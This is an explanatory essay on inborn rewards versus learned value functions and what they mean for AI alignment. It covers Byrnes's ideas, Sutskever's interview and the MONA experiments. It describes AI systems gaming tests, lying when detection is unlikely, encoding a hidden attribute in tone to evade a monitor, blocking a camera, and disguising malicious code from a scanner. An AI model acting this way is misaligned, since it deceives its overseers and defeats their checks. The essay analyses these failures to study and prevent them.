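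Rats provide some evidence of inborn concern for others. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped rats only if they were friendly towards them, which fits a reaction that depends on friendship. Byrnes concedes that there may be a simpler explanation, such as an inborn reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks. His full circuit would also predict that rats go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike, but he found no clear evidence that they do.

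Cultural variation is also consistent with the proposal. People can earn respect through wealth, piety, hunting or published research, depending on where they live. An inborn reward for approval, combined with learned ideas about what earns it, would produce this variety, but an inborn reward for one kind of success would not.

But the same variety could arise without any inborn social reward. A baby who gets milk from a smiling parent could learn to value smiles the way a monkey learns to value a light that predicts juice. A purely learned value for approval should fade once approval no longer brings any benefit, whereas an inborn reward should remain. The reliability of social desires that Sutskever described favours an inborn reward, but learning alone could also make these desires very widespread, because nearly all children depend on other people's goodwill.

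Byrnes suspects that the predictor used in sympathy is somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, and that the one for threats a person can see is in the amygdala. Damage to the first could explain why Elliot, one of the patients with frontal-lobe damage, was unmoved by pictures of people about to drown. It less easily explains why pictures of burning houses also left him unmoved. The patients' injuries were too large to test Byrnes's guess properly.

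Nobody appears to have tested the sympathy circuit as a whole. Byrnes says he is firmly convinced of the division between detectors and predictors, but he calls his examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative". He doesn't know exactly where the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is. He suggests finding an inborn face detector, tracing its connections and studying each target. He also predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. In a 2026 preprint of the same work, he still calls his answer a sketch.

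### Reward from evolution, value from experience

In Byrnes's account, the inborn part is closer to a reward function than to a value function. Suppose a student gives a wrong answer in class and her teacher looks displeased. Her discomfort comes from circuits that her genome built and serves as a negative reward. The next time she thinks of raising her hand, she feels dread before anyone has reacted. The dread is a learned estimate of what will follow, so it belongs to her value function. If later answers go well, the estimate should rise and the dread should fade, even though a displeased look would still hurt.

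In Sutskever's restatement, evolution hardcoded how emotions modulate the value function. This fits the student's case if he meant the inborn reactions that train her value estimates, but not if he meant the estimates themselves, because she learned to dread raising her hand from experience. The word "emotion" covers both her shame, an inborn reaction, and her dread, a learned estimate, so the claim that emotion is the value function applies at most to her dread.

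Reward and value are not entirely separate, because once a predictor can trigger an inborn reaction, a learned estimate helps produce the reward. When Marblestone imagines LeCun's complaint, his shame depends both on an inborn circuit and on what he has learned about LeCun. A person's reward function can therefore change in practice as they learn, even if its wiring stays the same.

Ackley and Littman's simulation also blurs the distinction between reward and value. Their evaluation network rates whole situations, as a value function does. The creatures learn from the change in rating between one situation and the next, V(s′) − V(s), which is the prediction error when there is no outside reward and the discount factor is 1. But experience never corrects the ratings, so they act as a fixed source of reward. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call this kind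 of inborn evaluation a "motivation system" and argue that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

The division between inborn reward and learned value could explain why hunger is less suited to modern life than the desire for respect. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the animal's fitness. Hunger does not meet this definition where food is plentiful. The desire for respect depends much more on learned concepts, so someone who moves to a new country can learn what earns respect there and start to want those things.

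## What learned value functions would mean for alignment

In his interview with Sutskever, Patel wondered whether emotions are an example of "alignment success", since they still guide people in a world so unlike the ancestral one. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend or value. If developers gave an AI a few built-in rewards and a value function that learned what leads to them in each new setting, its aims might also survive changes nobody planned for.

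People still want food, company and good standing, so they count as an alignment success if the standard is their inborn drives. They do less well by the standard of natural selection, which favoured leaving descendants, because many now use contraception or put off having children for a career that earns them respect. An AI developer's role is similar to natural selection's. She wants a result, chooses a reward that usually accompanies it, and gets a learner that pursues the reward. The human case suggests that rewards can keep their influence in a new environment, but not that they will produce the intended results.

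### Simple signals and how they fail

Sutskever thought emotions still work because they are simple. A reply to Steven Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design* makes a related argument about AI, that reward hacking (earning the reward by cheating) is easy to prevent if the reward function is simple enough to check.

Simplicity also has a drawback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that training compresses rich human values into a single score or a pass-or-fail check, which leaves a persistent gap between what developers reward and what they want. Hunger, Sutskever's example of a failure, has such a gap. An appetite for rich food worked well when food was scarce, but it does not account for how much food there will be tomorrow. A better value function would not help, because it would only make a person better at finding food.

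Sutskever named addiction as an exception to the robustness of the human value function, and it may be a fault in learning itself. Normally the prediction error shrinks as a person comes to expect a reward. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs prevent this by acting on dopamine directly, so that each dose produces a positive error however much the user expected. Suppose an estimate starts at 0 and changes by a tenth of the error each time. The estimate for a treat worth 1 never rises above 1, but the estimate for a drug that always produces an error of 1 reaches 5 after 50 doses. A 2007 experiment with rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, so the model is at best part of the explanation. The closest equivalent in AI is reward tampering, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes as an agent manipulating the channel that delivers its reward.

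### Tiring of a reward

Sutskever told Patel that people might dislike the results if a very powerful system pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He suggested that the answer might be to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense". People, he said, pursue one reward until they tire of it and then turn to another. He also mentioned governments, whose three branches constantly fight one another.

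Suppose someone has ten free hours, and an hour of work is worth 1.1 to her while an hour with friends is worth 1. If she never tired of either, she would spend all ten hours working. If each further hour of an activity is worth 10% less than the one before, she does best by spending five hours on each.

Tiring of a reward limits how much of it an agent wants today, but not how much the agent wants to secure for the future. Suppose being fed is worth at most 1 a day and the discount factor is 0.999 a day. A supply of food that lasts forever is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000, and raising the chance of such a supply from 99% to 99.9% is worth 9, as much as nine days of food. An agent that is full today would therefore still have a reason to acquire land, money and influence. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same improvement would be worth only 0.09, so a short time horizon restrains this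 agent more than being full does.

### Better generalisation

Sutskever described both the ability to learn human values and the ability to pursue them as fragile. He asked whether both weaknesses were examples of unreliable generalisation, his main concern about current models. He said that nobody could yet say what better generalisation would do, and he did not claim that it would solve alignment.

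Better generalisation could help a model that has learned not to deceive customers see that the same applies to investors, but it could also lead a model to apply bad lessons more widely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that reward hacking can happen even when generalisation is perfect, because the fault is in the reward. If human raters prefer flattering answers, a model that generalises perfectly will flatter everyone. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which training on low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

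### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever thought companies should try to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He suspected this would be easier than making it care only about people, because the AI itself would be sentient. He thought people feel empathy, even for animals, because they model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, which is the most efficient way.

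Nobody has shown that an AI would be sentient, and the argument has a gap even if it were. In Byrnes's account of sympathy, the same reused circuits can also lead a person to enjoy an enemy's pain. Shared circuits could therefore help an AI recognise suffering without making it want to prevent that suffering.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. He expected trillions and later quadrillions of them, so caring for sentient life might be a poor criterion if the goal is for people to keep some control. With 8 billion people and 8 trillion sentient AIs, an AI that added up everyone's welfare would accept a loss of one unit of welfare for every person in return for a gain of slightly more than 0.001 units for every AI.

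Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best, but he still wanted companies to have it on a short list of ideas. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it. He expected things to go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful AIs cared for sentient life. In the long run, he suggested, people might have to become partly AI themselves to stay involved, though he said he didn't like this solution.

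The proposal also leaves open how the system would come to care. No sensor detects sentience or welfare, so a developer would have to reward something she can observe, such as people's reports that they are happy. A value function would then learn what leads to those reports.

### Exploiting a critic's errors

A policy trained with a critic learns to do what the critic rates highly, including anything it overrates. Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test. It can fix the fault, which gives a 0.6 chance of a program that really works, or write code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer, which gives a 0.1 chance. The critic correctly puts the honest fix at 0.6 but wrongly puts the trick at 0.8. Training then makes the trick more common:

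| How often the agent uses the trick | Average according to the critic | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Anyone watching only the critic's estimates would think the agent was improving.

If the final score is accurate and the critic keeps learning, it corrects its overestimate of the trick. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for the trick falls on average from 0.8 to 0.56 after four uses, below its estimate for the honest fix. But if the final score comes from the same test, the trick succeeds every time and the estimate rises towards 1. The error is then in the reward, which the critic predicts correctly.

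Models can learn to exploit a faulty reward without a critic. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark, while R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against generalizing from a single model family and task design, but the comparison suggests that avoiding value functions would not prevent reward hacking.

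A critic adds errors of its own, and the more plans an agent considers, the more it is likely to overrate the one it chooses. Suppose 100 plans all have a real value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 0.89, even though the chosen plan is still worth only 0.5.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists defences for learned reward models that could also protect a critic, such as combining several models or penalising a policy for moving far from its starting point. If three critics rated the trick at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, a developer could use the lowest estimate, and training would no longer favour the trick. This works only if the critics make different mistakes, and critics trained on the same faulty test would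 probably share its fault.

### What an agent comes to want

The worry so far, that an agent will pursue its reward too well, assumes that the agent wants reward. Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it need not, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits came before it. If a trainer presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the agent becomes more likely to notice rubbish and pick it up. Finding out about the button later gives the agent no reason to seize it unless training has also strengthened thoughts about doing so.

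Human behavior partly supports this. Many people are sure that heroin would feel extremely good, yet don't want to try it. Their aims come from what past rewards have strengthened, and a large reward they have never experienced doesn't automatically become an aim.

An agent that chooses by its value estimates pursues whatever it has learned to value, which may not be what its designers rewarded. Suppose an agent that handles customer complaints gets a reward of 1 for each customer it helps. During training it can close a complaint only after helping the customer, so the two events always occur together, and its value function gives each a weight of 0.5. After a later software change, the agent can spend an hour either helping one customer or closing three complaints without helping anyone. Its value function assigns 1 to helping a customer and closing that complaint, and 1.5 to closing three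 complaints, so the agent closes the three.

Turner's argument applies even when the reward is what the designers wanted, as it was in this example. A comment on *Reward Function Design* makes the same point, that even a perfect reward function could leave an agent with other goals. Researchers call this problem inner misalignment or goal misgeneralisation.

An agent that keeps learning can recover. Each complaint it closes without helping brings no reward, so the weight on closing falls by a tenth each time. After seven such complaints, the weight is below 0.25 and helping looks better again. But continued learning can also remove a good aim. If an agent that has learned to value honesty finds that some lies bring more reward than telling the truth, the same process will reduce the value it places on honesty.

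### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless agents

Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Sutskever about agents that learn this way. He worries about future "brain-like" AI built around a critic, a world model and reinforcement learning. Giving learned value functions a larger role would move current systems toward that design.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes the reward function as a tiny part of a program that has a massive influence on what the program does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and becomes superb at winning. Swapping the two numbers would make it superb at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He claims that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be callously indifferent to whether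 people live or die, and that nobody knows the right one.

His example is a penalty for lying. In practice this penalizes getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects. Suppose the truth earns 0.5, a successful lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If the agent gets caught half the time, lying earns 0 on average, so the truth earns more. If it learns to get caught only one time in ten, lying earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favors careful lying over honesty.

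Byrnes makes the wider argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which is about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He sees only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could find the right actions to found companies or invent new sciences. One is imitation of people, which he thinks gives language models nearly all their abilities and explains why they aren't ruthless. The other is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. Such a search can lead an AI with a harmless aim, like making a person happy, to drug them by force.

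He doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would come out with new fields of science, as humanity did. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that this selection would gradually replace what they had learned from human text.

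People are also consequentialists, but most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this to inborn social rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, he writes that these rewards seem to prove that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. He told the interviewer Liron Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that he has been trying to relate his work on social instincts to reinforcement learning. Even so, he says only that a solution "probably exists", because kindness might also depend on having a human body and growing up among other people.

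### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters doubted that AI must rely on either imitation or ruthless consequentialism. One thought it more than 50% likely that character training, which teaches a model to behave like a good person, would keep future language models nice even if they continued to learn. Developers could repeat the training as the model changed, and the model could judge new lessons by its existing values, as people do.

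Byrnes answered in the same discussion that character training works because a model has learned from human text what honest people tend to do. If everyone on the internet lied right after promising to be honest, training a model to promise honesty would make it lie. The further a model moves from its original training, the less reason he sees for the method to work. A developer could instead use a separate AI judge that never changes, but he expects that strong training would teach the model to fool the judge and weak training would not stop it from drifting.

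Another commenter asked which concepts the value function would attach to. An agent evaluates only its own representation of the world, so it could place a high value on concepts such as keeping promises, obedience or caution. The commenter conceded that a long search might find plans that the agent rated as highly obedient when they weren't. But an agent with that weakness would also do badly at ordinary tasks, so developers would have to make planning more robust anyway, and this might make good aims more robust too. The argument is promising for errors in the agent's own estimates but less convincing for errors in the reward, since an agent can be very good at its work and still deceive the people who score it.

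A third reply was that genuinely caring about friends can work better than pretending to, because someone who only pretended would probably get found out and end up with fewer close friends. Overseers could watch an AI far more closely than friends watch one another, by recording everything it does, examining its internal workings and running experiments on it. Byrnes replied that keeping up a pretence is easy for anyone who doesn't find it emotionally draining, and that losing close friendships matters only to someone who wants them. He also expected a superintelligence to recognise when people were testing it.

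The same commenter argued that people came to care about others because evolution favoured those who seemed to be good allies, and that similar selection should work on AI. Byrnes objected that evolution selected the human reward function, whereas developers normally write an AI's reward function themselves. This part of the dispute depends on where human social desires come from, which is unsettled. If ordinary learning from rewards is enough to make people care about approval, an AI might learn to care about it from people too. If caring about approval requires special inborn circuits, as Byrnes believes, developers would have to build an equivalent.

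One commenter complained that Byrnes was reasoning about hypothetical systems, and another expected customers to reject badly behaved AI long before anyone built a superintelligence. Byrnes named some results that would trouble him. For example, he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pre-training, used only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and still got an AI that was not psychopathic. His argument is most convincing for agents that learn almost entirely from rewards. It is weaker for language models trained with a critic, because the critic can speed up training without removing what they learned from human text.

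### Inspecting a critic

Developers can examine a separate critic by showing it two situations that differ in one respect and comparing its estimates. If it gives 0.55 to an honest but incomplete program and 0.9 to the same program with its tests disabled, training is likely to encourage the agent to disable tests. Developers can discover this before the agent disables any. If the final reward also favors disabling tests, a critic that predicts the reward accurately will reveal that too.

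Comparing a critic's ratings can mislead a developer if she compares the wrong cases. Suppose a critic has learned Byrnes's penalty for getting caught, and rates the truth at 0.5, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 1. If she tested it only on obvious lies, she would conclude that it rated honesty above lying. To find the problem, she would have to test it on lies that would fool her, which are the hardest for her to think of.

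Interpreting the critic's internals would be harder still. Byrnes asks a commenter to imagine a world model with 10 million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand concept numbers. He doubts that anyone could tell from the list whether the plan would kill people. The system might also consult and change its model five times a second, so any explanation would soon be out of date. The commenter had suggested simulating each plan and looking for harmful results, but someone would still have to recognise harm among the unlabelled concepts. Work on emotion directions in Claude shows that researchers can already label some internal signals, though far from all.

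Byrnes argues that if an inspection did find a harmful aim, retraining the system in the same way would probably produce the same aim again. Using the inspection as a training signal might only teach the system to hide its thoughts. Farquhar and colleagues have a similar concern about monitoring. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

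Inspecting a critic also has limited value if developers discard it after training. The inspection can reveal what training encouraged, but the finished policy may have learned something else.

### Human approval instead of outcomes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for any later reward it makes possible, even if it does so by cheating. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This judgement, the approval, serves as a value estimate, but it is based on what a person, or a model standing in for one, expects to happen instead of what does happen.

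Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 1 on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. With no discounting, the totals are 1.9 and 1.5, so ordinary training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the later score has no effect on the choice of tests, so a little extra approval for thoroughness is enough to favour the thorough ones.

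Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran almost this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on high-quality tests it had never seen. With MONA, the model wrote better code but earned a lower measured reward. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

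In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Models trained with either method almost entirely avoided penalties, but the one with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

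The model trained without MONA had learned to hide information about the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described the loan as small compared with her income. For an English applicant with identical finances, it stressed how little money was left after expenses. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using the nationality.

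In the third experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent pushes in one box in 10 steps, its total reward is 0.9. If it spends 30 steps blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes, its total is 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. The planning method calculated values directly from the rewards, so the agents cheated because an accurate value function gave cheating a higher value, not because a critic made a mistake.

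In the same task, the researchers added random errors to the approval. Some agents then had to plan further ahead to succeed, but even with large errors there was a planning horizon at which they did the task without cheating, so approval doesn't have to be perfect.

The approval in MONA does have to be independent of outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed model made a decision on each rewritten application, and the result served as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this influenced the fixed model. VinePPO's counts of successful continuations depend on outcomes in a similar way. A method that makes a critic more accurate could therefore undo the protection MONA provides.

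### What approval can't do

MONA removes an agent's incentive to prepare a cheat several steps ahead, but the agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It could also flatter the overseer or give a misleading reason for an action. *Proof-of-Use* notes that judging intermediate steps may be harder to exploit than judging outcomes, but that models can learn to fool the judge. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as an overseer can accurately evaluate, and using other methods to catch cheating within a step.

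The evidence is also limited to small tasks. The experiments with language models had two steps, while Sutskever recommended value functions because of tasks with thousands. In a long task, an overseer would have to judge early steps without knowing how they turned out, which is the problem that learning from outcomes is supposed to solve.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. For example, top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder, and only afterwards recognised that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it.
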